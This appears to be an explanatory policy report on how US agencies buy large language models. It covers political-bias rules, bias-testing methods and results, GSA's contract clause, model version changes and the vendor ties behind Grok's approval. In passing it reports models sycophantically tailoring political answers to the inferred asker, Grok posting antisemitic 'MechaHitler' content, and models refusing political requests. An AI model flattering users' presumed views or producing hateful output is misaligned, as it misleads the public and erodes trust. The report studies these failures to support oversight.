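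Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026, and those policies must include a process for staff to report biased outputs. The memorandum is due to expire on December 11, 2027, but the executive order has no expiry date, and terms already in a contract would normally stay in force.

### The Energy Department's instructions

On May 8, 2026, two months after the deadline, the Energy Department sent its contracting officers a letter on how to apply OMB's memorandum. The letter covers purchases in which AI is a "predominant function", but for now excludes the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories.

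Before inviting offers, the office that wants the AI must complete an impact assessment, which covers what bias testing the system needs. The solicitation should set minimum accuracy levels, require a plan for testing and reducing bias, and include criteria for judging how well each bidder manages risk. The system then needs testing for accuracy, bias and security before launch.

The department also wrote a contract clause that bars the system's answers from promoting or disadvantaging any party, ideology or viewpoint, unless a user asks for a particular perspective. The vendor must test for political and demographic bias, recheck the system every year, and give notice before model changes that are likely to affect its neutrality. It must also fix serious bias at its own expense. If it doesn't, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract.

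This clause is stricter than the president's order because a system can breach it by systematically favouring one side, even if nobody intended it to. But the department doesn't define how much favouring counts as systematic. It also leaves the testing to the vendor, and the phrase "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites" doesn't make clear who writes the questions.

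The Pentagon took longer, issuing templates on October 20, 2026 for documenting, requesting and enforcing the two principles. It told its components that they could tailor the language to each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A model could therefore meet one agency's definition of neutrality but not another's.

### How paired prompts work

The usual test of political bias is to make the same request about opposite political sides and compare the answers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 responded to a request to criticise Christianity with a long list of harms. When given the same request about Islam, it refused to make a "blanket attack" and offered a more guarded critique. Either answer might look reasonable on its own, so the bias is visible only when the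 two are compared.

A grader, usually another LLM, then scores each pair of answers for even-handedness, meaning how similar they are in depth, tone and willingness to help. Testers often also count refusals and mentions of the opposing view.

Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group Center for AI Safety, score a model's tone and helpfulness separately because a high score on one can hide a failure on the other. For example, a model could treat all sides evenly but be useless because it refuses every political request, or it could be helpful but manipulative because it writes enthusiastic propaganda for whichever side the user prefers.

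An agency could write pairs of questions about its own service. For a food-aid chatbot, one question might come from someone who complains that the programme wastes taxpayers' money, and the other from someone who complains that it leaves families hungry. The chatbot should explain the rules equally well to both. None of the published tests below is this specific.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

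For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested its own models on about 500 questions. It wrote five questions on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of the tested models, graded the answers for five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage and political opinions that a model presented as its own. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones did.

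OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because people seldom ask ChatGPT politically slanted questions, so it doesn't show how the model handles such questions. The test also left out answers based on web searches, although public chatbots often work in a similar way, by looking up an agency's documents.

Phan and colleagues compared models from several companies. They chose 50 pairs of topics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and asked each model to praise and criticise both sides, which gave 1,000 pairs of requests per model. They also ran a public set of paired requests from Anthropic. The table shows their results for five models that were current in spring 2026.

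| Model | Balanced tone | Helpfulness | Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs | Refusals on Anthropic's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% | 7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% | 10% |

GPT, Gemini and Claude all score about 40% on the stricter measure of tone, though an agency that saw only the Anthropic column might conclude that they are close to neutral. The differences between the three are too small to justify choosing one over another, but Grok 4.3 did clearly worse on both measures. Grok 4.1 Fast, an earlier and lighter model from the same developer, scored 47.4% for balanced tone, so a result for one Grok model is weak evidence about the next.

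The researchers also trained a small open-weight model on about 1,000 prompts, which raised its score for balanced tone from 20.9% to 61.5%. If larger models improve as much, the Energy Department's demand that vendors fix bias at their own expense may be reasonable.

People, rather than a model, can grade the answers. For *Measuring Perceived Slant*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans on answers from 24 models about 30 political topics. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). People saw less slant when the researchers instructed models to be neutral, and an agency can add such an instruction without changing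 models.

### Why the results change with the prompt and the grader

A model's answers can depend heavily on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models questions from standard political surveys and collected 30,990 responses. On the 500 most partisan items from one survey, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. Adding a line that identified the asker as a conservative Republican lowered that share to 14–43%, while a line identifying the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%.

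The researchers suggest that models treat an ordinary survey question as coming from someone who wants a left-leaning answer. They asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear, and the models picked the Democratic option 75% of the time even with no information about the asker. Models can be unreliable when describing their own behavior, but the shift in their answers is large either way. For a public service, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear may matter more than its average lean. An agency could check for this by adding a line about the user's politics to its test questions and seeing whether the advice on benefits changes.

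The format of a test can also produce much of the apparent bias. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that in a Washington Post test, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, got a similar 38% for Claude. That share fell to 16.7% when the replication removed the Post's word limit, to 9.3% when it also removed the system prompt, and to zero when it also excluded questions on fringe positions. GPT-5.5 still gave only left-leaning arguments 15.8% of the time. A model with room for only a sentence or two may leave out the other side, so an agency that wants brief answers may get more one-sided ones.

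Adding instructions to a model can raise one score and lower another. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website, its balanced-tone score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Results from a vendor's test of its consumer website may therefore not apply to the model an agency reaches through a direct connection.

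Scores also depend on which model does the grading. GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% for balanced tone when Claude graded it and 26.8% when Gemini did. Gemini scored higher than Claude when GPT-5.5 or Gemini was the grader, but slightly lower when Claude or DeepSeek was. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains why GPT-5 and Claude disagreed as graders, most of all about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed although one of them was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude gave such pairs lower scores.

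An agency can't fairly compare two bidders' bias scores if each company used its own questions and grader. It would need to run the same test on every model, preferably with more than one grader and with people checking a sample, but M-26-04 doesn't require any of this.

### The dispute over the rule

Supporters argue that a government serving people of every political view shouldn't give them a partisan tool. Many Democrats also see a left-wing slant, so the complaint isn't only Republican. The conservative Manhattan Institute argues in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that AI systems should be accurate and neutral on lawful differences of values, because people may otherwise pick whichever AI confirms their existing beliefs. Jose Arrieta, a former federal technology official, told Federal News Network that M-26-04 was "not about banning models at all" and would give purchasing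 staff cover to ask vendors harder questions.

Industry's main complaint is that the standard is vague. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told GSA that its draft contract terms on the principles were hard to implement because models produce probable answers and can't be perfectly accurate. It asked GSA to require "commercially reasonable efforts" instead, according to a report by Taiwan's 商傳媒, *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). GSA later softened its wording on factual answers. Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

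Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argues that LLMs have no mechanism for determining what is factual. An agency can still check a chatbot's accuracy by comparing its answers with the agency's own rules and counting the errors. The complaint is stronger for neutrality, which has no such answer key. The two principles may also conflict, since Phan and colleagues cite earlier research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left.

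Hickok's objection to vendors assessing themselves is harder to answer. OMB doesn't specify how detailed a model card must be, and Hickok points out that the card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias". Agencies need to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", but this gap has narrowed as agencies place new orders, which must include the terms. Hickok also objects that complaints go to the vendor. OMB requires agencies to have their own reporting process, but only for "agency users", so someone who gets a slanted answer from a public chatbot may be able to report it only to the vendor.

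Critics also see the rule as political. The order names only one ideology, DEI, and Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump saying at the signing that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". Andrew Hall, one of the researchers behind the survey of 10,007 Americans, wrote in *AI’s Political Architecture* that the administration hadn't explained how to define or measure bias, or how to avoid sliding into government censorship. The later texts are more balanced, and the Energy Department's clause protects every party and viewpoint equally. The greater danger is in enforcement, because officials with no fixed test could be strict with a company they dislike and lenient with one they favour.

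Hickok cites Grok as evidence of leniency. Civil society groups, including Hickok's own, complained to OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing antisemitic outputs among others, but the administration kept expanding its use. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government a model that isn't truthful were "pretty harsh". Hickok found in March 2026 that the administration hadn't imposed any repercussions.

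No agency is yet publicly known to have rejected a vendor or ended a contract under the order or M-26-04. Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over what the Pentagon could do with them, not after a failed bias test, though he has called the company "woke". Agencies don't have to publish the bias evidence they receive or explain how they judge it, so one could have marked down a bidder for poor documentation without the public knowing.

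## What can the government demand once it has signed the contract?

An agency that finds its chatbot giving slanted or wrong answers after launch can insist only on what the contract requires. For LLMs bought through GSA, the main terms are in GSAR 552.239-7001, a standard clause in GSA's supplement to the FAR. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and gives the government broad rights to test a model and stop using it, but much weaker rights to keep a model that works.

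GSA published drafts of the clause in March and June 2026 and received more than 75 comments over the summer. It issued the final version as a class deviation, so the clause applies until GSA rescinds it or completes formal rulemaking, as Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

### Which contracts contain the clause

Contracting officers must include the clause in GSA's new contracts for LLMs and can decide whether to add it to existing ones. GSA also planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule through Refresh 34, an update scheduled for November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's October 2026 alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It is unclear whether GSA met that date, so an agency ordering through an older Schedule contract should check that it includes the clause. An agency that buys outside GSA's contracts has to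 write its own terms, as the Energy Department did for political bias.

The final version of the clause covers purchases of chatbots, AI agents and similar products if an LLM is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. GSA's June draft applied when an LLM "processed" such data. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell to the government, called that wording ambiguous in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

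GSA also extended the clause to document and productivity tools that use an LLM. The June draft had exempted LLMs embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, according to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026). OMB's M-25-22 has a similar exemption, so an agency buying an office suite wouldn't have to test its AI assistant under that rule, but would still have a contractual right to test it later. If a contractor's staff draft letters with their own chatbot, the clause doesn't apply unless the government gets access to the tool or the contracting officer specifies otherwise.

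### Who owns the data and the custom work

Under the March draft, published as GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the government owned what it put into a model, the model's answers, and any custom development it paid for. Vendors couldn't use this material to train or improve their models, or to guide their marketing and business decisions. GSA kept those rules in June and refined the definitions in the final version, which makes clear that a vendor keeps its own reference material even when the model draws on it for an answer.

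Suppose an agency pays a vendor to train a model further on 5,000 old benefit letters. Under the draft's terms, the agency owns the letters and the customised version, while the vendor keeps the base model. If the agency changes vendors, it can take the letters, but the customised version may be useless without the right to run the base model.

The agency should also export what it needs before the contract ends. The vendor must then delete the government's data and custom developments, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", and document the deletion, according to Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. (Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text, which software often uses to search documents.)

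GSA's final version also protects information about how the government uses a model, which it calls "government usage context". For example, a vendor's logs might show that a tax agency had suddenly asked thousands of questions about one industry, and someone reading them could guess that an investigation was under way. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had warned about the $1 deals, proposed a similar test, which would protect information that exists because of government use and reveals how the government operates, even if no single record does so on its own.

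The clause overrides any conflicting vendor terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. A vendor therefore can't train on the agency's conversations, even if its standard terms would allow it. But the vendor's acceptable use policy might not conflict with the clause, in which case the policy still applies.

### When the vendor has to report a problem

A contractor must tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. Using an agency's files to train a public model would clearly qualify. A chatbot giving someone the wrong deadline probably wouldn't, because GSA asks vendors only for reasonable efforts at accuracy.

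Under a separate rule, the contractor must report within seven calendar days any material change to a model that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails, or makes answers less truthful or the service less effective. Zava notes that the report must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any harm the vendor found.

The seven days start when the contractor identifies the problem, which could be long after the change. If a vendor notices the damage 20 days after changing a model and then uses its full seven days, the agency finds out 27 days after the change. By then, a service that handles a million questions a year would have answered about 74,000 with the worse model. A vendor that never tests its model on benefits questions might not find the problem at all.

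Agencies can also get some information about how the system produced an answer. For AI agents, the contractor must supply a summary of recorded steps, including the sources the system retrieved and how it routed requests between models. An agency could learn from this summary that its application has started using a different model, as can happen when Salesforce reroutes requests. But the contractor only has to summarize steps the system records. If a required feature doesn't exist when the agency awards the contract, the vendor may develop it on a best-efforts basis.

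The drafts also required contractors to name the models they used. GSA proposed a deadline of 30 days after award in March, then 120 days after work starts in June, unless the contract set another date. Both deadlines come too late to help an agency choose between offers, so an agency that cares which model it gets should ask in the solicitation.

### Testing the model and suspending it

GSA reserved the government's right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses, so an agency doesn't have to wait for the vendor to report a problem. The government can test the system as deployed, with the agency's own settings, and the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the necessary tools.

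The March draft let the government keep its test questions secret. The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to use widely available evaluation methods instead of undisclosed ones made for the government. Vendors have a fair complaint, since they can't easily correct or dispute a failing result on a test they can't see. But OMB's M-25-22 already tells agencies to keep their own test data from vendors.

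The government may also suspend use of a model "at any time". Under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted until the vendor had satisfactorily fixed the performance problems. Without that wording, an agency no longer has to tie a suspension to poor performance. This makes it easier to act quickly, but also easier to act for a bad reason. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Suspending a public chatbot also leaves people without answers unless the agency has a phone line or a second model ready.

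If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor may have to help pay for removing the model. In March, GSA proposed no limit on the contractor's share. In June it proposed a cap, with each contracting officer filling in the percentage, and it later settled on 25% of the affected order. A contractor with a $400,000 order would owe at most $100,000. If the cap depends on the price paid, a contractor would owe at most about 12 cents on the $0.47 order for Gemini.

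### What changed between the drafts

| Issue | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted government uses | "Any lawful Government purpose", with no refusals based on vendor policy | Lawful-purpose licence removed | No reported return of the licence |
| Ideological neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the president's two principles | Stricter duty to follow them | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
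| Foreign control | Only American AI | Preference for US companies; ban on components from companies controlled by adversary governments | Limits remain, with exceptions for some open models and software |
| Duties passed to subcontractors | Contractor answers for every provider of the AI | Separate terms for four kinds of company | Terms follow government data |

**Permitted uses.** The March licence would have stopped a vendor from enforcing its own usage limits against the government. This rule would have been hard to carry out because GSA also said vendors needn't retrain their models. A vendor could have switched off its filters and still supplied a model whose training led it to refuse some requests.

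Industry objected strongly to the March draft (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026), and GSA dropped the licence in June. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the narrower terms. An agency now has more reason to read a vendor's acceptable use policy before it chooses a model. If the policy forbids advice on individual benefit claims, the agency may have to negotiate an exception or buy something else.

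*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA made the neutrality duty stricter in June. Business groups then objected. BSA wanted a softer standard, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that integrators can't guarantee the neutrality of a model another company built. ACT (2026), which represents app developers, worried that the principles could cover ordinary, good-faith decisions about training data.

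The final version drops the ban on building partisan judgments into a model. If asked, vendors must still document how they test against the "unbiased AI principles", even though GSA removed the list of those principles. Tillipman welcomed the change, but the president's order still applies, so agencies may need to add contract terms to satisfy OMB's M-26-04.

The new duty also fits resellers poorly. GSA wants the contractor to make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model, but a reseller of Claude or ChatGPT can't design or train them. It can pass on documents and press the developer for answers.

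GSA's March draft banned any component that a non-US entity had developed or controlled. That would have excluded both of the cases M-25-22 left open: the American product built on a Chinese model and the French model running in US data centres.

The June draft would have allowed the French model, though contractors had to maximise their use of models from US companies. It would have banned the Chinese model if its developer was subject to the Chinese government's direction or control, which isn't always easy to establish for a private company. PSC welcomed this shift to screening by risk. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes how Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. After these objections, GSA made exceptions in the final version but kept requirements on origin and foreign control.

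**Subcontractors.** The June draft had separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these terms could apply to companies that had never signed anything with the prime contractor. PSC called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may not know who has downloaded them.

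Nvidia, which makes AI chips and releases models, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely agreed. It removed the four roles and now defines a subcontractor as a supplier that handles government data in connection with the contract.

The prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause and must use its "best efforts" to vet subcontractors. Will presents this as stricter than the "due diligence" in the June draft. Wiley describes it as best efforts *to conduct* due diligence, which could be a weaker duty because a contractor might try hard and still not complete the vetting.

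In April, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) warned that heavy burdens could drive companies out of the federal market. In the summer, Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, saw many improvements in the final text but thought parts of it could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

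### What if an agency wants to run downloadable weights?

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. GSA's final clause treats models with published weights differently depending on what else the developer has published.

| Category | What is public | Must the contractor pass down foreign-control terms? |
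|---|---|---|
| Fully open model | Architecture, weights, code and datasets | No |
| Open-weight model | Weights, but not the training code and data | No exception |
| Open-LLM component | Source code, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it | No |

Many well-known downloadable models, including Meta's Llama, count as open-weight rather than fully open because their developers keep the training data private. GSA's categories don't clearly cover a model whose developer publishes the weights and training code but not the data. Such a model isn't fully open, but GSA's definition of open-weight describes both the code and the data as unavailable.

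There is a reasonable case for distinguishing fully open models from those that release only their weights. Outside researchers can inspect a fully open model's training data for slanted or malicious material, but they can learn little from weights alone about how a model learned to behave. Nvidia also has a strong argument that who runs the server matters more for protecting data than who trained the model, because a model running on a government server doesn't need to send anything to the company that trained it.

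An agency that downloads an open-weight model and has its own staff run it on its own servers has no model vendor to sign the clause. It controls the data and the updates, but has nobody to ask for a successor model or notice of declining performance. It also has to do all the testing itself.

If the agency instead hires a contractor to host the same model, the clause should apply, because the agency is buying a service built on an LLM. The developer never sees the agency's data, so it doesn't count as a subcontractor and doesn't have to sign anything. But the contractor has to consider who controls the developer. An agency could run into trouble with a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, even if the contractor ran it in Virginia with no connection to China.

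The exceptions for fully open models excuse contractors from passing foreign-control terms down the supply chain, but they may not allow the contractor itself to use a model from a company under an adversary's control. An agency considering a fully open Chinese model should first get the contracting officer's interpretation in writing.

### Replacing version A with version B

Suppose an agency has tested a benefits chatbot that runs on version A of a vendor's model and approved it for public use. The vendor then announces that it will retire version A and offers version B instead.

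If the contractor controls the retirement of model A, it must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to model B while A is still running. The minimum overlap is 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, as it has been since the March draft. Zava doesn't read "reasonable efforts" as a guarantee, and advises buyers to agree on when the overlap starts and how they will access both models.

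A weaker rule applies when another company controls the retirement. The contractor must pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide B as soon as it is available. This rule probably covers many OneGov orders, because they go through resellers.

On September 30, 2026, for example, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30 and recommended Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. A reseller that took all five business days to pass on the notice would have told its customers on October 7, leaving them 54 days to test the new model. OpenAI planned to shut down its Evals tools, which developers use to test models, also on November 30. An agency that relies on a vendor's testing tools could therefore have to rebuild its tests at the same time as it needs them to evaluate a replacement model.

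During the overlap, the agency can put the same saved questions to both models. Say it asks 1,000 questions and gets these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 900 | 60 |
| **A wrong** | 20 | 20 |

Model A scores 96% and model B scores 92%. The 80 questions that only one model answered correctly are the most informative. If the models were equally good, those questions should split about evenly, and a split more uneven than 49 to 31 would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. A alone got 60 right and B alone got 20, so B is almost certainly worse on questions like these. Staff can then read B's wrong answers to those 60 questions to see whether better instructions would fix them. An agency that saved A's answers can make this comparison even if the vendor never offers both models at the same time, as long as the correct answers haven't changed.

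GSA's rules for replacing a model cover notice and access, so whether an approval given for model A still holds for model B depends on who gave it and why. FedRAMP certified the cloud service, and that certification normally continues when the provider adds B. The agency's authorization to operate covers the whole system, and agency officials have to decide whether the change creates enough new security risk for another review. If the chatbot is high-impact, OMB requires the agency to reassess it after a significant modification. None of these approvals makes A's accuracy results valid for B.

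If B fails the agency's tests, the replacement rules don't oblige the vendor to keep A running. The agency can try new instructions, suspend the chatbot or move to another company's model, but each option takes time. The agency would do better to negotiate a right to stay on A until B passes, though a reseller can't promise that without the developer's agreement. An agency that holds a model's weights can keep running the old version while it decides, if it has the staff and computers.

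## What stops ties between officials and vendors from deciding the choice?

GSA's contract clause applies only after an agency has chosen a vendor. Several older laws limit how officials' investments, job prospects and outside roles can affect the choice. They mainly prevent personal financial gain and unfair competitions. They do much less about friendship, political loyalty or donations, and some don't apply when an agency gets a model almost free or links to one without buying it.

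The best-documented test of these laws involves Grok and its maker, xAI. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, spent at least $250 million supporting Trump in the 2024 election, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence. Musk then worked for the administration until May 2025. Grok now helps power America.gov, a federal chatbot meant to be a single entry point to government services.

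### The main safeguards

| Safeguard | What it does | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest statute (18 U.S.C. 208) | Bars officials from working on a specific matter in which they have a financial interest | Justice Department |
| Special government employee status | Lets temporary staff work up to 130 days a year, subject to the conflict-of-interest statute | The employing agency and the Justice Department |
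| Procurement Integrity Act | Bars leaks of bids and evaluations before an award; makes officials report job talks with bidders; bars some officials from taking a contractor's pay for a year | Justice Department; agencies can also cancel the contract |
| Organizational conflict rules | Keep a company from writing the requirements for a contract it wants, or from judging its own products | Contracting officers |
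| Ban on contractor contributions | Bars federal contractors from giving to federal candidates, parties and political committees | Federal Election Commission; Justice Department for deliberate violations |
| Bid protests | Let a company challenge a purchase that it lost or couldn't compete for | GAO and the Court of Federal Claims |
| Inspectors general | Investigate misconduct and waste, and recommend changes | They report to the agency and Congress, and can refer crimes to the Justice Department |

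Section 208 bars officials from taking part "personally and substantially", including by giving advice, in a contract or other particular matter in which they have a financial interest. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025) quoted it in a letter to the White House about Musk. The financial interests of a spouse, a minor child, a company the official helps run and a possible future employer also count, so an official whose husband owns xAI shares can't sit on a panel that compares Grok with Claude. Deliberate violations carry prison terms of up to five years.

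Ethics regulations exempt holdings of up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares. An official with $10,000 of shares in Google's parent company could therefore help choose Gemini. xAI's shares weren't publicly traded in 2025, so this exemption didn't cover them.

Friendship and political loyalty aren't financial interests. Under a separate ethics rule, officials should stay out of a decision when a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, for example because they worked for the vendor within the past year. But a breach leads to discipline rather than prosecution, and the agency can authorise the official to take part anyway.

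The organizational conflict rules could become more important as vendors send staff to help agencies. xAI, for example, has promised to provide engineers to help agencies adopt Grok. If those engineers helped an agency write the requirements for its next chatbot, the contracting officer would have to consider whether xAI could still compete fairly for the contract.

### Musk's status and the waivers for AI officials

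Musk was a special government employee. Staff with this status often keep outside jobs, and many don't have to publish their finances. Fortune (2025) reported that only those who work more than 60 days and earn above a certain level must do so. The House Democrats complained that Musk was managing his own conflicts of interest and that the administration hadn't published his financial disclosures. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, told Fortune that Musk had obeyed all applicable federal laws.

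Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was expanding the use of Grok in federal agencies while he was still in government (*Musk’s DOGE Expanding His Grok AI in US Government, Raising Conflict Concerns*, carried by The Jackpot). Musk would have broken section 208 only by personally taking part in a decision to use Grok, so his staff's enthusiasm for it isn't enough. *Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (2025), a critical review of Musk's time in government by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, found that some of his actions may have broken the conflict-of-interest law, while many others violated only norms.

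An official with a conflict of interest can ask for a waiver. The official must fully disclose the interest, and whoever appointed them must decide that it is unlikely to affect the integrity of their work. Agencies can't grant waivers retroactively, as the consumer group Public Citizen notes in *Ethics Rules that Apply to SGEs and Elon Musk*. The weakness is that the administration that wants the official's help also decides whether the conflict matters.

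One waiver went to Robert Hayes, a former xAI executive who became acting chief AI officer at the US Patent and Trademark Office. The Lever, an investigative news site, obtained ethics records showing that Hayes could keep 22,100 xAI shares, according to Jacobin's *Elon Musk’s Grok Has Friends in High Places* (2026). Between starting the job in September 2025 and getting the waiver in November, he would have had to stay out of any matter that affected xAI's value.

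Hayes works on intellectual property policy, and the records don't show that he chose a model for anyone. But a chief AI officer can waive OMB's testing requirements for a high-impact system. If Hayes's ethics waiver covers such decisions, an official with a stake in Grok could decide whether a service built on Grok, or on a rival model, must meet every requirement.

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee, also received a waiver, which the White House published. When NBC News asked about a waiver for Musk, the White House Counsel's office replied that it had "no disclosures responsive to your request". That could mean Musk never had a waiver or that the White House hadn't released it yet.

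### Where the safeguards stop

Suppose the White House tells GSA to put a product on its price list. Section 208 doesn't apply to the president or vice president. It does apply to their aides, but an aide with no financial stake in the vendor can pass on the instruction without violating Section 208. The Procurement Integrity Act doesn't forbid the instruction either. A rival would struggle to protest, because its own product would stay on the list, as ChatGPT would if GSA added Grok. Federal purchasing rules bar officials from giving anyone preferential treatment, and an inspector general could investigate whether they had. But a vendor's competitors and the public have no easy way to enforce that standard.

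The ban on political contributions by contractors covers only the company's own money, so its officers, employees and shareholders can usually donate theirs. The company itself can donate to an inaugural fund, because the fund doesn't count as a political committee. The ban may not cover a model maker that sells only through a reseller, since the reseller holds the contract. A donation becomes a bribe if the donor gives it in exchange for an official act, but prosecutors have to prove the exchange, and a favorable decision a year later doesn't prove that there was one.

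The rules on ties between officials and vendors only partly cover a $1 order. Section 208 has no minimum amount, so an official who owns part of the vendor can't place even a $1 order for its product. The Procurement Integrity Act's ban on leaks applies only to competitive purchases, which seems to leave out an order placed without quotations. A rival could try to protest the order, but it would gain only the chance to sell its own product for a dollar. By the time the $1 order leads to larger ones, it is too late to protest the first.

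An agency that only links to a chatbot isn't buying anything, so there is no competition to protest or contract to cancel, and OMB's rules on buying AI don't apply. Section 208 could still apply, because it covers decisions other than contracts, but only if the official who chose the link had a financial interest. Ethics rules also forbid employees from using public office to endorse a product, though whether a link counts as an endorsement depends on how the page presents it.

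### How Grok left GSA's price list and came back

GSA staff met xAI representatives on June 4, 2025, soon after Musk left the government. A source told FedScoop that Musk didn't attend (*Grok for Government appears stalled for now*). The talks had evidently progressed by the end of the month, because an xAI service agreement on the reseller Carahsoft's website included the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25".

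In early July, Grok posted antisemitic comments on Musk's social network, X, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a software update. On July 14, xAI announced that it was on the GSA schedule and had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). The Pentagon offered contracts of the same size to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Warren (2026) later cited a former Pentagon employee who had told NBC News that xAI was a late addition to the group and lacked the usual track record.

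GSA then dropped the deal. People inside the agency told WIRED, which also reviewed emails, that leaders had rushed staff to make Grok available before abruptly dropping it, according to Belanger (2025), in *US government agency drops Grok after MechaHitler backlash, report says*. Newswav's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk’s xAI a huge contract* quotes one unnamed employee, who recalled that managers asked "Where are we on Grok?" a week after the antisemitic posts, and staff replied, "Do you not read a newspaper?" It adds that GSA hasn't definitively confirmed why it dropped the deal.

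Some of this account doesn't depend on anonymous sources. By mid-August, Carahsoft had removed its federal listing for xAI, and GSA had announced deals with xAI's competitors but not with xAI. GSA told FedScoop that it was treating all companies equally and that a model's absence didn't reflect a final decision.

Later in August, Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's purchasing arm, wrote to staff that "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". WIRED obtained the email, and Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* quotes it. Carahsoft's contract changed the following week, and by that Friday, agencies could order Grok 3 and Grok 4 from GSA's online shop.

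This email is the strongest document in the case because a named official, Gruenbaum, wrote it at the time, and GSA carried out the request by the end of the following week. But Gruenbaum didn't name the person at the White House or give a reason. Musk and Trump had fallen out publicly that summer, and Engadget notes that GSA's approval of Grok seemed to stall afterwards. Politics may have helped both to keep Grok off the list and to put it back.

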